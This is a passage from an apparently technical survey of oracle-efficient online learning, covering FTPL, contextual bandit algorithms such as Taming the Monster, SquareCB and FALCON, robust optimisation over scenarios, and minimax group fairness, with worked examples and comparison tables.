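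FTPL takes the minimum of the noisy losses, while exponential weights correspond to a smoothed version of the minimum. The two values differ by at most about $d\log(T/\sigma)$. Because the noise is Gaussian, this implies that the two learners' average predictions on past inputs are also close. A *surprise lemma* extends this closeness to the next input by limiting how often a function that has been small on past inputs can be large on the next one. An adversary can concentrate an input on a region only if the region has probability at least $\sigma$ under $\mu$, and at most $1/\sigma$ separate regions can be that large. The imaginary learner has low regret because the Gaussian noise keeps its predictions stable.

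The main bounds compare as follows, for binary labels and up to logarithmic factors:

| Result | Inputs | Labels | Must sample from the population? | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haghtalab and colleagues | smoothed | any | yes | $\sqrt{dT/\sqrt\sigma}$ |
| Block and colleagues | smoothed | any | yes | $\sqrt{dT/\sigma}$ |
| Wu and colleagues | independent | any | no | $d^{1/2}T^{3/4}$ |
| Okoroafor and colleagues | independent | from a known class | no | $\sqrt{d^*T}+\sqrt{dT}$ |
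| Buzaglo and Hazan | independent | any | no | $\sqrt{dT}$ |
| Voitovych and colleagues | smoothed | any | no | $d\sqrt{T/\sigma}$ |

Voitovych and colleagues also cover real-valued predictions with convex losses. In round $t$, their learner averages $t$ separate runs of the noisy optimisation, so it needs about $T^2/2$ oracle calls over $T$ rounds.

AI models contributed to both papers. Voitovych and colleagues had spent the summer working on a $T^{3/4}$ bound when GPT-6 Astra proposed Gaussian FTPL on September 6, 2026. The next day, Hazan asked the model about independent inputs, and it produced a four-page proof that already used the disagreement argument. Buzaglo and Hazan then worked with the model to replace the proof's counting step, which did not extend to infinite classes.

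### Learning from one's own decisions

In a *contextual bandit* problem, the learner sees an input, picks one of $K$ actions and observes only the loss of that action. For example, a lender who refuses an applicant never finds out whether that person would have repaid. Buzaglo and Hazan reduce this problem to binary classification when the inputs are independent but an adversary sets the losses.

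In each round, with probability $\gamma$, the learner chooses an action uniformly at random and records the input, action and cost. Each policy $h$ is treated as a yes/no classifier for whether $h$ would choose action $a$ on input $x$. The recorded pairs $(x,a)$ are independent draws from a fixed distribution, so the bound for Gaussian FTPL applies to them. In all other rounds, the learner runs Gaussian FTPL on these records and takes the noisy leader's action. This needs at most $K$ calls to an oracle that returns the smallest total cost.

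Exploration adds at most $\gamma T$ to the regret. FTPL learns from about $\gamma T$ records, so its regret on them is about $\sqrt{\gamma T\log N}$ for $N$ policies. Scaling up from explored actions to all rounds multiplies this by $K/\gamma$, which gives $K\sqrt{T\log N/\gamma}$. Balancing the two terms gives regret of order $K^{2/3}T^{2/3}(\log N)^{1/3}$, up to logarithmic factors in $T$. Earlier oracle-efficient algorithms with a $T^{2/3}$ bound required knowledge of the input distribution or extra samples from it, and the best earlier bound without such access was of order $T^{4/5}$.

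The guarantee takes effect only over long horizons. With three actions and a million policies, the exploration rate in Buzaglo and Hazan's theorem is 100% unless $T$ is at least about eight million, so over a shorter horizon the learner would choose every action at random.

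## Contextual bandits: learning from the outcomes of one's own choices

A news site uses a few facts about each reader, such as their location and what they have read before, to choose which of $K$ articles to show them at the top of its front page. It learns whether the reader clicks on that article, but not whether they would have clicked on any of the others. This is a contextual bandit problem. Buzaglo and Hazan achieved regret of order $T^{2/3}$ for this kind of problem when an adversary sets the losses. If readers and their tastes are independent draws from a fixed distribution, oracle-efficient algorithms can reduce the regret to order $\sqrt T$.

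In round $t$, nature draws a context $x_t$ and a reward $r_t(a)$ between 0 and 1 for every action $a$. For the news site, the reward is 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. The site picks an action $a_t$ and sees only $r_t(a_t)$. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to every context, and the site wants to do nearly as well as the best of $N$ policies in a class $\Pi$. If $\pi^*$ is the policy with the highest expected reward, the regret is

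$$\sum_{t=1}^T\big(r_t(\pi^*(x_t))-r_t(a_t)\big).$$

The choice of article does not affect who arrives next. (When decisions change future states, the problem becomes reinforcement learning.)

The best possible regret is of order $\sqrt{KT\ln N}$. With ten articles, a million readers and a million policies, that is about 12,000 lost clicks, ignoring constants. EXP4, a version of Hedge for partial feedback, achieves this rate even against an adversary, but like Hedge it updates a weight for every policy in every round.

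### Importance weighting

If the site knew how every past reader would have responded to every article, it could find the best policy with one call to a CSC oracle. *Importance weighting* fills in the missing responses. The site chooses articles at random and records the probability $p_t(a_t)$ of each choice. It then credits the article it showed with a reward of $r_t(a_t)/p_t(a_t)$ and every other article with 0:

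| Reader | Article shown | Probability | Clicked? | Sport | Politics | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | sport | 0.5 | yes | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | weather | 0.1 | no | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | weather | 0.1 | yes | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 4 | politics | 0.4 | yes | 0 | 2.5 | 0 |

These invented rewards are correct on average, because an article that the site shows with probability $p$ receives $r/p$ with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, which averages $r$. The site can therefore estimate the click rate of any policy, even one it has never used, by averaging the invented rewards of the articles that the policy would have picked. Each reader now has a reward for every article, so the log is a CSC data set in which the costs are the negative rewards.

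The estimates can be very noisy. In this log, a policy that picks politics for readers 1 and 4 and weather for readers 2 and 3 gets an estimated 3.1 clicks per reader, although no policy can get more than one. The variance of a policy's estimate in one round is at most the average of $1/p(\pi(x)\mid x)$ over readers, where $p(a\mid x)$ is the probability that the site shows article $a$ to reader $x$. To evaluate a policy accurately, the site must therefore show, reasonably often, the articles that the policy would pick. *Doubly robust* estimates reduce the noise by starting from a regression model's prediction for every article and applying importance weighting only to the model's error on the article shown.

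### From uniform exploration to a low-variance distribution

*Epoch-greedy*, which John Langford and Tong Zhang published in 2007, shows random articles to some readers and uses the policy that did best on those records for the rest. Balancing the clicks lost to exploring against those lost to following an imperfect policy gives a rate of $(K\ln N)^{1/3}T^{2/3}$, with the same $T^{2/3}$ as in Buzaglo and Hazan's reduction. For a million readers, ten articles and a million policies, this is about 52,000 lost clicks, more than four times as many as at the best possible rate. Epoch-greedy needs at most one oracle call per round, but it loses clicks by showing articles that no good policy would choose.

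*Efficient Optimal Learning for Contextual Bandits* (Dudik, Hsu and colleagues, 2011) gave the first oracle-efficient algorithm with the optimal $\sqrt T$ rate. It begins with an impractical method called Policy Elimination. In each round, this method draws a policy from a distribution chosen so that every remaining policy's reward estimate has variance at most $2K$, and it adds a small probability $\mu$ to every article. It then discards every policy whose estimated reward is clearly below the highest.

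It is not obvious that one distribution can keep the variance low for a huge class of policies at once. Dudik and colleagues prove that one exists by imagining a game. One player picks a distribution $W$ over the remaining policies, and an opponent picks a distribution $Z$ over the same policies to make the average variance as large as possible. If the opponent had to move first, the player could copy $Z$. Writing $Z(a\mid x)$ for the probability that a policy drawn from $Z$ picks article $a$, the variance for reader $x$ would then be at most

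$$\sum_a\frac{Z(a\mid x)}{(1-K\mu)Z(a\mid x)+\mu}\;\le\;\frac{K}{1-K\mu},$$

because each of the $K$ terms is at most $1/(1-K\mu)$. This is at most $2K$ if $\mu\le1/(2K)$. By the minmax theorem, the order of moves does not matter, so some fixed $W$ keeps the variance below $2K$ whatever the opponent picks.

Policy Elimination has to list the remaining policies and know the distribution of readers. Dudik and colleagues' practical version, Randomized UCB (2011), replaces the distribution with past readers and searches for $W$ using a CSC oracle and the ellipsoid method, a general technique for convex optimisation. The number of oracle calls is polynomial but enormous. In *Taming the Monster*, Agarwal, Hsu and colleagues (2014) put it at about $T^5$ per round, which is $10^{10}$ with only 100 readers. They also report that Dudik and colleagues called their own work the "monster paper".

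### Taming the Monster

Agarwal and colleagues reduced the total to about $\sqrt{KT/\ln N}$ calls over all $T$ rounds. Their algorithm gives each policy a weight $Q(\pi)$ and shows article $a$ to reader $x$ with probability

$$Q^\mu(a\mid x)=(1-K\mu)\sum_{\pi:\,\pi(x)=a}Q(\pi)+\mu .$$

The weights may add up to less than 1, in which case the policy with the highest estimated reward gets the rest. Let $\widehat{\mathrm{Reg}}(\pi)$ be the difference between that policy's estimated reward and the estimated reward of $\pi$, and let $b_\pi=\widehat{\mathrm{Reg}}(\pi)/(100\mu)$. The weights must satisfy a regret constraint and a variance constraint:

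$$\sum_\pi Q(\pi)\,b_\pi\le 2K,\qquad \widehat{\mathbb E}_x\!\left[\frac1{Q^\mu(\pi(x)\mid x)}\right]\le 2K+b_\pi\quad\text{for every }\pi\in\Pi .$$

Here $\widehat{\mathbb E}_x$ is an average over past readers. The regret constraint puts most of the weight on policies that have done well. The variance constraint requires precise estimates for those policies but allows rougher ones for policies that already look bad, so the site does little exploration to evaluate them.

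There is one variance constraint for every policy, which could mean an exponentially large number of them. Agarwal and colleagues find suitable weights by coordinate descent, which changes one weight at a time:

1. Set all weights to zero. Call the oracle once to find the policy with the highest estimated reward, which is needed to compute $b_\pi$.
2. If $\sum_\pi Q(\pi)(2K+b_\pi)$ exceeds $2K$, scale all the weights down until it equals $2K$.
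3. Call the oracle to find the policy that violates its variance constraint by the most.
4. If there is a violation, increase that policy's weight and return to step 2. Otherwise stop.

Step 3 needs only one call because the size of the violation is, up to constants, a sum over past readers. If $\hat r_s(a)$ is the importance-weighted reward of article $a$ for past reader $x_s$, the site passes the oracle the rewards

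$$\hat r_s(a)+\frac{100\mu}{Q^\mu(a\mid x_s)} .$$

The extra term is a bonus for articles that are rarely chosen under the current weights. The oracle therefore returns a policy that has done well or would make very different choices, and often one that does both to some degree.

Agarwal and colleagues prove that the loop stops by defining a potential that combines the estimated regret with a measure of how far the choice of articles is from uniform. When the weights are recomputed after $\tau$ readers, the potential starts at no more than $\tau\mu\ln(1/(K\mu))/(1-K\mu)$ and cannot fall below zero. Scaling the weights down never raises it, and each increase of a weight lowers it by at least $\tau\mu^2/(4(1-K\mu))$, so there are at most $4\ln(1/(K\mu))/\mu$ increases. The algorithm sets $\mu$ to about $\sqrt{\ln N/(K\tau)}$ and recomputes the weights only when the number of readers has doubled,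 which gives the bound on the total number of calls. With ten articles, a million policies and 95% confidence, the recomputation after a million readers takes at most about 7,000 calls.

No algorithm that works this way can use far fewer calls. Agarwal and colleagues construct problems where any weights that satisfy the variance constraints must be spread over $\sqrt{KT/\ln N}$ policies, up to logarithmic factors, and each call returns only one policy.

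Online Cover, a faster variant, keeps a small fixed number of policies and updates them after every example. It has no regret guarantee. It was tested on classifying 781,265 news documents, where the learner found out only whether its chosen label was right. Online Cover took 12 seconds and had an error rate of 5.3%, compared with 5.1% for a classifier that saw every correct label and 14.8% for a learner that explored uniformly at a fixed rate. However, Online Cover did best when it kept just one policy, so a small, shrinking amount of uniform exploration was enough for these documents. The experiment therefore provides little evidence that the balanced distribution is useful in practice.

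### Regression oracles

Because CSC is intractable in the worst case, practical implementations often replace it with regression. *Practical Contextual Bandits with Regression Oracles* (Foster, Agarwal and colleagues, 2018) builds its algorithm around regression from the start. The learner has a class $\mathcal F$ of functions $f(x,a)$ that predict the reward of each action, and the oracle returns the function with the smallest weighted squared error on past data. An exact formula gives this function when the class is linear, and gradient methods suit many other classes. The drawback is that the theory assumes *realisability*, which here means that the true expected reward is some function $f^*$ in $\mathcal F$, though individual clicks can still be random.

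The RegCB algorithm considers every function that fits the log almost as well as the best one. For each article, it finds the highest reward that any of these functions predicts, and it shows the article for which this prediction is highest. To find the prediction, RegCB adds an imaginary record in which the current reader gave the article a reward of 2, and raises the record's weight until the fit to the real data worsens by a set amount. RegCB did well in experiments, but its regret can be almost linear in $T$ on some artificial problems.

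Foster and Rakhlin (2020), in *Beyond UCB*, achieved the optimal rate with a much simpler algorithm, SquareCB. It uses an *online regression oracle*, which predicts each loss before seeing it. Its total squared error must exceed that of the best function in $\mathcal F$ by at most $\mathrm{Reg}_{\mathrm{Sq}}(T)$, whatever the sequence. When a reader arrives, SquareCB does the following:

1. Get a predicted loss $\hat y_a$ for every article $a$, and let $b$ be the article with the lowest one.
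2. Give every other article the probability
$$p_a=\frac{1}{K+\gamma(\hat y_a-\hat y_b)},$$
and give $b$ the remaining probability.
3. Draw an article from these probabilities, observe its loss and pass the result to the oracle.

Suppose three articles have predicted losses of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and $\gamma=20$. The second article's gap is 0.1, so its probability is $1/(3+2)=0.20$. The third has a gap of 0.3 and a probability of $1/(3+6)\approx0.11$. The first gets the remaining 0.69. With $\gamma=200$, the probabilities would be about 0.94, 0.04 and 0.02.

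This inverse-gap rule keeps two kinds of regret small. An article with gap $g$ costs $g$ if the predictions are right, and the site shows it with probability $1/(K+\gamma g)$, so its expected cost is below $1/\gamma$. Together, all the seemingly worse articles cost less than $K/\gamma$. The other danger is that one of them is really the best. Suppose the oracle has overestimated its loss by $e$, while the other predictions are correct. Showing $b$ instead then costs $e-g$. If $p=1/(K+\gamma g)$ is the probability of showing the misjudged article, the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means gives

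$$e\le\frac\gamma4\,p\,e^2+\frac1{\gamma p},\qquad\text{so}\qquad e-g\le\frac\gamma4\,p\,e^2+\frac K\gamma .$$

The term $pe^2$ is the oracle's expected squared error in this round, because the oracle is tested on the misjudged article with probability $p$. A large error therefore either causes little regret or soon adds to the oracle's measured error. When errors on the other articles are included, the regret in each round is at most $2K/\gamma$ plus $\gamma/4$ times the expected squared error. Summing over the rounds and choosing the best $\gamma$ gives regret of order $\sqrt{KT\,\mathrm{Reg}_{\mathrm{Sq}}(T)}$. For a finite class, the oracle can achieve $\mathrm{Reg}_{\mathrm{Sq}}(T)\le2\ln|\mathcal F|$, so this rate is optimal.

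SquareCB needs to store the log only if the oracle does, and its guarantee holds even if an adversary picks the readers. But the constants in Foster and Rakhlin's bound are large. With ten articles, a million functions and 95% confidence, the bound after a million readers is about 12 lost clicks per 100 readers, which is more clicks than many sites get. After 100 million readers, it falls to 1.2 per 100.

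### Twenty fits for a million readers

Good efficient algorithms exist for fewer classes in online regression than in offline regression, where standard software fits a model to a batch of past data. *Bypassing the Monster* (Simchi-Levi and Xu, 2020) showed that offline regression is enough when contexts are independent draws. Its algorithm, FALCON, divides the rounds into epochs, fits a regression model at the start of each epoch and applies the inverse-gap rule to that model until the next. It needs $O(\log T)$ fits, or $O(\log\log T)$ if $T$ is known in advance. If each epoch is twice as long as the last, a million readers require about 20 fits.

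Under the inverse-gap rule, the predicted regret for each reader is at most $K/\gamma$, and $1/p_a$ is at most $K$ plus $\gamma$ times the gap of article $a$. These inequalities have the same form as the regret and variance constraints in *Taming the Monster*, but they hold for every reader without a search over policies. Simchi-Levi and Xu interpret FALCON as implicitly maintaining a distribution over all possible policies that satisfies the required conditions.

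| Algorithm | Oracle | Calls over $T$ rounds | Regret, up to logarithms in $T$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch-greedy | CSC | at most $T$ | $(K\log N)^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ |
| Randomized UCB | CSC | about $T^6$ | $\sqrt{KT\log N}$ |
| *Taming the Monster* | CSC | about $\sqrt{KT/\log N}$ | $\sqrt{KT\log N}$ |
| RegCB | offline regression | $O(T^{3/2})$ | nearly $T$ in the worst case |
| SquareCB | online regression | $O(T)$ | $\sqrt{KT\log\lvert\mathcal F\rvert}$ |
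| FALCON | offline regression | $O(\log T)$ | $\sqrt{KT\log\lvert\mathcal F\rvert}$ |

### When no function in the class is right

The guarantees for CSC algorithms compare the site with the best policy in its class, whatever the readers are like. The regression guarantees rest on a much stronger condition, that the model of click rates is correct. Suppose the site has two articles and 5% of all readers would click on the second. Readers who have visited 0, 1 or 10 times before arrive in equal numbers, and their click rates for the first article are 2%, 6% and 6%. The best policy shows the first article to anyone who has visited before, and a CSC oracle with enough data would find this rule. But the straight line that best fits the first article's click rates predicts about 3.8%, 4.0% and 6.2%, so a site that relies on it shows the wrong article to everyone on their second visit. More data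 would not help, even though another straight line would lead to the right choices.

Foster and Rakhlin show that if some function in $\mathcal F$ is within $\varepsilon$ of the true expected loss everywhere, SquareCB's regret with a suitable $\gamma$ increases by at most an amount of order $\varepsilon\sqrt K\,T$. For ten articles and $\varepsilon=0.01$, this is about three lost clicks per 100 readers, ignoring constants. This rate does not fall as more readers visit, so the bound is useful only if the model is very accurate.

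On the other hand, competing with the best policy in a class is of little use if every policy in the class is bad. Simchi-Levi and Xu point out that under realisability the site competes with the best policy of any kind, so low regret means that the site is making good choices.

### The Bake-off

*A Contextual Bandit Bake-off* (Bietti, Agarwal and Langford, 2018) compared practical versions of these methods on more than 500 data sets, most of them ordinary classification problems. To simulate a bandit problem, Bietti and colleagues treated each label as an action and told the learner only whether its chosen label was correct. All the methods used linear models, with oracles that made small updates after each example instead of solving the optimisation problem exactly. The study predates SquareCB and FALCON.

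The main competitors were RegCB, a version of Online Cover without uniform exploration (Cover-NU), and $\varepsilon$-greedy, which picks a random action with a fixed probability. There was also a plain greedy method, which fits a regression model and always takes the action that looks best. The table gives the number of data sets on which the first method was significantly better, minus the number on which it was significantly worse:

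| Comparison | Fixed settings, 330 data sets | Settings tuned for each of 530 data sets |
|---|---|---|
| RegCB against greedy | 7 | 30 |
| RegCB against Cover-NU | 26 | −37 |
| Greedy against Cover-NU | 10 | −93 |
| Greedy against $\varepsilon$-greedy | 54 | 58 |

With fixed settings, RegCB did best and the greedy method was a close second, even though it never explores on purpose. In theory, the greedy method can fail completely. For example, if the first few readers ignore a good article, the site may never show it again. Bietti and colleagues suggest that the greedy method avoided this problem because the contexts varied. Different readers make different articles look best, so the learner ends up trying many of them. When they tuned the settings for each data set, Cover-NU did best, although it had the most settings to tune. On some data sets, both RegCB and the greedy method did far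 worse than Cover-NU.

These data sets may make exploration look less important than it is on a news site. Of the 525 standard classification problems, 404 have only two labels, so a learner that finds out one label is wrong can soon switch to the other. On the 89 held-out data sets with at least three actions, Cover-NU beat greedy by a margin of six. The data were also stationary, whereas readers' interests change.

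Details that do not appear in the regret bounds made a large difference. With tuned settings, greedy did significantly better on 136 data sets and worse on 42 when losses were recorded as −1 for a correct choice and 0 for a mistake, instead of 0 and 1. When Bietti and colleagues compared ways for $\varepsilon$-greedy to learn from the log, regression with each example weighted by $1/p_t(a_t)$ beat CSC with importance-weighted losses by a margin of 133 data sets.

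Less exploration also makes the log less useful. A site that always shows the article it rates highest cannot use importance weighting to test a policy that would choose differently. *Infinite Action Contextual Bandits with Reusable Data Exhaust* (Rucker, Zhu and Mineiro, 2023) addresses a related problem with infinitely many actions. An earlier inverse-gap method for that setting puts its leftover probability on a single action, which leaves the importance weights undefined. The paper's algorithm spreads all the probability smoothly, but needs more computation per round.

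### Many similar actions

The regret of SquareCB and FALCON grows with $\sqrt K$, which is a poor guarantee for a site with 10,000 articles. If many of the articles are similar, a click on one should also provide information about others. Qin and Zhang (2026), in *Taming the Monster Every Context*, gave a general method, OE2D, that uses this information with only $O(\log T)$ calls to an offline regression oracle. In the main case, it fits a reward function $\hat f$ at the start of each epoch and gives each reader $x$ the distribution $p$ that minimises

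$$\max_a\Big\{\hat f(x,a)-\sum_{a'}p(a')\hat f(x,a')+\frac1\gamma\,C(p,a)\Big\},$$

$$C(p,a)=\sup_{g,g'}\frac{(g(a)-g'(a))^2}{\varepsilon+\sum_{a'}p(a')(g(a')-g'(a'))^2}.$$

$g$ and $g'$ range over the possible reward functions for this reader, and $\varepsilon$ is a small positive constant. The *coverage* term $C(p,a)$ is large if two functions can differ on article $a$ while agreeing on the articles that $p$ usually shows. Minimising the maximum therefore makes the site favour articles with high predicted rewards while showing enough others to learn about every article.

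If the articles have nothing in common, $C(p,a)$ is at most $1/p(a)$. Under the inverse-gap rule, this is at most $K$ plus $\gamma$ times the gap of $a$. Dividing by $\gamma$ gives $K/\gamma$ plus the gap, and the gap cancels against the lower predicted reward of $a$. The whole expression is then at most $2K/\gamma$ for every article, so the inverse-gap rule is a good solution in this case. If the rewards for each reader are linear in $d$ features of the articles, $d$ replaces $K$. For 10,000 articles with 20 features each, this makes the regret bound about 22 times smaller, ignoring constants and logarithms.

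Qin and Zhang also explain why the same rule works with both kinds of regression oracle. The proof for SquareCB bounds each round's regret by the oracle's squared error on the actions it is tested on, while the proof for FALCON relies on coverage. Qin and Zhang prove that any distribution that balances predicted reward and coverage well enough also satisfies the kind of per-round bound that SquareCB needs.

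Coverage is hard to compute in general. Finding $C(p,a)$ for even one distribution and one article requires maximising over pairs of functions, and this problem is not concave for general classes. Qin and Zhang therefore replace $C(p,a)$ with upper bounds that are easier to compute in particular cases, such as linear rewards. Like FALCON, their main method requires contexts to be independent draws from one distribution. They also extend it to some changes in that distribution and to reward models that are only approximately right.

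## Robust optimisation: doing well on the worst of many objectives

*Robust optimisation* looks for a solution that does well even in the worst of several scenarios, whereas contextual bandit algorithms try to do well on average over many readers. For example, a health agency can train ten volunteers to spread a message through a social network. It does not know which friendships will carry the message, so it draws up 100 scenarios, each with a different set of friendships that do. It wants the ten volunteers who would reach the most people in their worst scenario.

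This choice is NP-hard even for a single known scenario. However, a greedy method, which repeatedly adds the volunteer who would reach the most new people, always reaches at least $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of the maximum. *Robust Optimization for Non-Convex Objectives* (Chen, Lucier and colleagues, 2017) showed how to use an approximate method like this to find an approximately robust solution.

### Multiplicative weights over scenarios

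Let $L_1,\dots,L_m$ be the losses in the $m$ scenarios, each between 0 and 1. The best worst-case loss of any single solution is

$$\tau=\min_x\max_i L_i(x).$$

The oracle takes weights $w(i)$ on the scenarios and returns a solution whose weighted average loss is at most $\alpha$ times the lowest possible, where $\alpha\ge1$. This is often no harder than optimising for a single scenario. The greedy method also works for a weighted average of networks, and a weighted average of training losses is just another training loss. Chen and colleagues' algorithm repeats two steps for $T$ rounds:

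1. Give each scenario a weight proportional to $e^{\eta S_i}$, where $S_i$ is the total loss of all earlier solutions in scenario $i$ and $\eta=\sqrt{\ln m/(2T)}$.
2. Call the oracle with these weights to get a solution $x_t$.

It then outputs the uniform mixture of $x_1,\dots,x_T$. The weights follow the multiplicative rule behind Hedge, except that they grow where losses are high. Their regret bound gives the first inequality below:

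$$\max_i\frac1T\sum_t L_i(x_t)\;\le\;\frac1T\sum_t\sum_i w_t(i)L_i(x_t)+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln m}T}\;\le\;\alpha\tau+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln m}T}.$$

The best robust solution has a loss of at most $\tau$ in every scenario, and therefore in every weighted average of the scenarios. The second inequality follows because the oracle's solution has at most $\alpha$ times that loss.

With 100 scenarios and an additive error of 0.05, the algorithm needs 3,685 oracle calls ($2\ln 100/0.05^2$, rounded up). With 1,000 scenarios it needs 5,527. A sharper regret bound for the same kind of update reduces both numbers to a quarter.

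### Why the output is a mixture

Suppose the agency can protect only one of two towns from flooding, and either might flood. Its worst-case loss is 1 whichever town it protects, but if it chooses by tossing a coin, its expected loss is 1/2 in both scenarios. Randomising helps little if the agency decides only once, because the unprotected town may still flood. A classifier makes many decisions and can draw a new solution from the mixture each time, so its average loss will be close to its expected loss.

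Even when a good single solution exists, it can be hard to find. Chen and colleagues prove this with *set packing*, the NP-hard problem of finding $k$ sets in a list that do not overlap. Each of the $m$ elements that the sets may contain becomes a scenario, with $k<m/4$, and a solution consists of $k$ items. There are two kinds of item:

- Each scenario has $k$ decoys, which cost $1/k$ each in that scenario and nothing in the others.
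- Each set on the list has one item, which costs $2/m$ in the scenarios of the elements it contains and $1/(km)$ in the rest.

The oracle's problem is easy here, because the $k$ decoys of the scenario with the lowest weight are always optimal. An even mixture of these decoy solutions has an expected loss of $1/m$ in every scenario. But if $k$ non-overlapping sets exist, their items form a single solution with a worst-case loss below $3/m$. Otherwise, each solution on its own has a worst-case loss of at least $4/m$. Finding a single solution within $1/m$ of the best one is therefore NP-hard, even with an exact oracle.

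This difficulty can often be avoided in prediction problems. If the loss is a convex function of the prediction, averaging the predictions of all $T$ solutions gives a single predictor that is at least as good as the mixture in every scenario. The loss need not be convex in the model's weights, so the method applies to ordinary neural network training.

### Experiments with digits and networks

Chen and colleagues trained neural networks to recognise handwritten digits in four versions of each image, the original and three corrupted ones. They tested four sets of corruptions, with 50 rounds per run. The table gives the cross-entropy loss on the worst version, averaged over ten runs. A classifier that gives every digit a probability of 1/10 has a loss of 2.30.

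| Method | Backgrounds | Shrinking | Pixel noise | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on one version (best of four) | 8.85 | 7.19 | 1.82 | 8.75 |
| Equal weights, one random version per image | 2.06 | 1.74 | 1.30 | 1.46 |
| Adaptive weights, one random version per image | 1.38 | 1.48 | 1.29 | 1.36 |
| Adaptive weights, all versions of each image | 1.31 | 1.30 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Average prediction of the 50 networks in the row above | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.33 |

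Adaptive weights helped a lot with backgrounds and hardly at all with pixel noise. The largest gain came from averaging predictions. But averaging never increases this loss for any collection of networks, so the last row is not evidence that the adaptive weights help. The theorem does not strictly apply, since it assumes losses of at most 1.

Chen and colleagues tested influence maximisation on a network of 7,115 Wikipedia users, making ten scenarios by keeping each link with a probability of 1%. After 200 rounds, the robust mixture of ten-person groups reached an average of 94 users in the worst scenario. A group chosen greedily for the average scenario reached 82, and a mixture of the groups chosen greedily for each scenario reached 57. The best single group in the robust mixture did 99.5% as well as the whole mixture, so randomisation was hardly necessary on this network. On one artificial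 network of 100 nodes, though, the best single group did only about half as well as the mixture.

### The worst-off group

The scenarios can also be groups of people. The lender with ten regions used this method to find a rule that did well in every region, and *Minimax Group Fairness* (Diana, Gill and colleagues, 2020) applies it to demographic groups. For $K$ groups, the paper's algorithm needs $\ln K/(2\varepsilon^2)$ calls to a weighted ERM oracle, or 461 for ten groups and $\varepsilon=0.05$. The groups may overlap, and the classifier does not need group membership as an input.

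A common alternative requires every group to have the same error rate. If one group is hard to predict, this may only be possible by making more mistakes on the others. A minimax solution makes the highest group error rate as low as possible, so no group has a higher error rate than the shared rate of a solution that equalises them.

Diana and colleagues compared minimax and equal-error classifiers on COMPAS, a data set of arrests in Florida used to predict reoffending, with groups defined by race and sex. The minimax classifier's training error was about 32.5% on the worst group and as low as 29.5% on others. The equal-error classifier did worse on every group, with training errors of 38–39%. On a larger data set of network connections, the minimax classifier's worst-group error was 0.22% in training and 0.29% on held-out data.

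The oracle assumption holds exactly for linear regression, where standard software finds the best weighted fit. For classification, Diana and colleagues replaced the number of mistakes with a convex substitute, such as the log-loss in logistic regression. The guarantee then covers the worst group's log-loss, but not its error rate. On data from a Portuguese bank, the substitute worked well, because average and worst-group performance traded off in a similar way under both measures.

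Minimising the worst error can also mean neglecting other groups. If one group's outcomes are almost random, the algorithm may put most of the weight on that group, even though its error can't be reduced much. Diana and colleagues therefore give a second algorithm that minimises overall error while keeping every group's error below a chosen limit. Its bound on oracle calls is much larger, at 17.6 million for ten groups and $\varepsilon=0.05$.

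*Multi-group learning* instead requires the predictor to do nearly as well on each group as the best hypothesis for that group. *Sample-Optimal Multi-Group Learning with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026) gives an algorithm that does this even when the class of groups is infinite. It needs about $(d_G+d_H)/\varepsilon^2$ examples, up to logarithmic factors, where $d_G$ and $d_H$ are the VC dimensions of the groups and the hypotheses. Earlier algorithms needed more data or had to keep track of every pair of a group and a hypothesis. The new algorithm makes polynomially many oracle calls, but the oracle must optimise over such pairs, which is a stronger requirement than ordinary ERM.

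### Approximate optimisers in online learning

In Chen and colleagues' algorithm, the oracle receives the current round's weights before it answers, so its error affects each round separately. FTPL instead calls its oracle on past losses to choose the next round's decision, so a multiplicative error can invalidate the guarantee.

With an exact oracle, the imaginary player in the proof for FTPL loses at most $B_t-B_{t-1}$ in round $t$, where $B_t$ is the lowest total loss of any fixed decision so far. With an $\alpha$-approximate oracle, the bound becomes $\alpha B_t-B_{t-1}$. Summing over all rounds gives

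$$B_T+(\alpha-1)\sum_{t=1}^T B_t ,$$

which grows as $T^2$ if $B_t$ grows steadily.

*Playing Games with Approximation Algorithms* (Kakade, Kalai and Ligett, 2007) gives an example where FTPL fails. Suppose a router has 100 routes. For the first 100,000 packets, every route has a delay of 1 per packet. Then each route in turn has a delay of 1 per packet for 100,000 packets, while the others have none. The congested route's past total is never above 200,000, and after the first phase no route's total is below 100,000. An oracle with $\alpha=2$ may therefore return the congested route every time. The router's total delay would then be 10.1 million, compared with 200,000 for any fixed route. FTPL's usual formula would add noise of up to about 22,000 to each total, so an oracle with $\alpha=3$ could still return the same routes. The paper also shows that following the leader can fail in a similar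 way with a standard greedy algorithm for set cover, and that noise of order $\sqrt T$ does not prevent this.

With an approximate oracle, a more realistic goal is low *$\alpha$-regret*, which is the learner's total loss minus $\alpha$ times that of the best fixed decision. For example, a delivery firm that visits the same customers every day can use an algorithm whose tours are at most 1.5 times as long as the shortest. The firm then aims for a total travel time not much more than 1.5 times what the best fixed tour would have taken.

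Kakade and colleagues achieve this by replacing FTPL with a form of gradient descent. Their algorithm keeps a point in the space of decision vectors and moves it a small step against each day's losses. It then uses the oracle to correct the point and find a mixture of real tours that costs no more than the corrected point, whatever tomorrow's traffic is. The correction must not move the point farther from any mixture of tours scaled up by $\alpha$. The points then have low regret against the best scaled-up tour, whose cost is $\alpha$ times the cost of the best real tour. The firm draws a tour from the mixture, so its expected $\alpha$-regret is low too.

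The difficulty is the number of oracle calls needed for each correction. Kakade and colleagues' method takes many small steps. Garber's *Efficient Online Linear Optimization with Approximation Algorithms* (2017) reduced the number of calls with the ellipsoid method. Hazan and colleagues reduced it further by querying the oracle at the centre of the region of directions still to be checked, so each answer removes at least 18% of that region.

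| Method | $\alpha$-regret over $T$ rounds | Oracle calls per round |
|---|---|---|
| Kakade and colleagues | $O(\sqrt T)$ | $O(T)$ |
| Garber, fewer calls | $O(T^{2/3})$ | $O(\log T)$ on average |
| Garber, lower regret | $O(\sqrt T)$ | $O(\sqrt T\log T)$ on average |
| Hazan and colleagues | $O(\sqrt T)$ | $O(\log T)$ |

The table leaves out the dimension, which matters in practice. On a network with 840 street segments, Hazan and colleagues' bound for a million rounds is about 95,000 oracle calls per round, while FTPL with an exact oracle needs only one.

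### Corrupted training data

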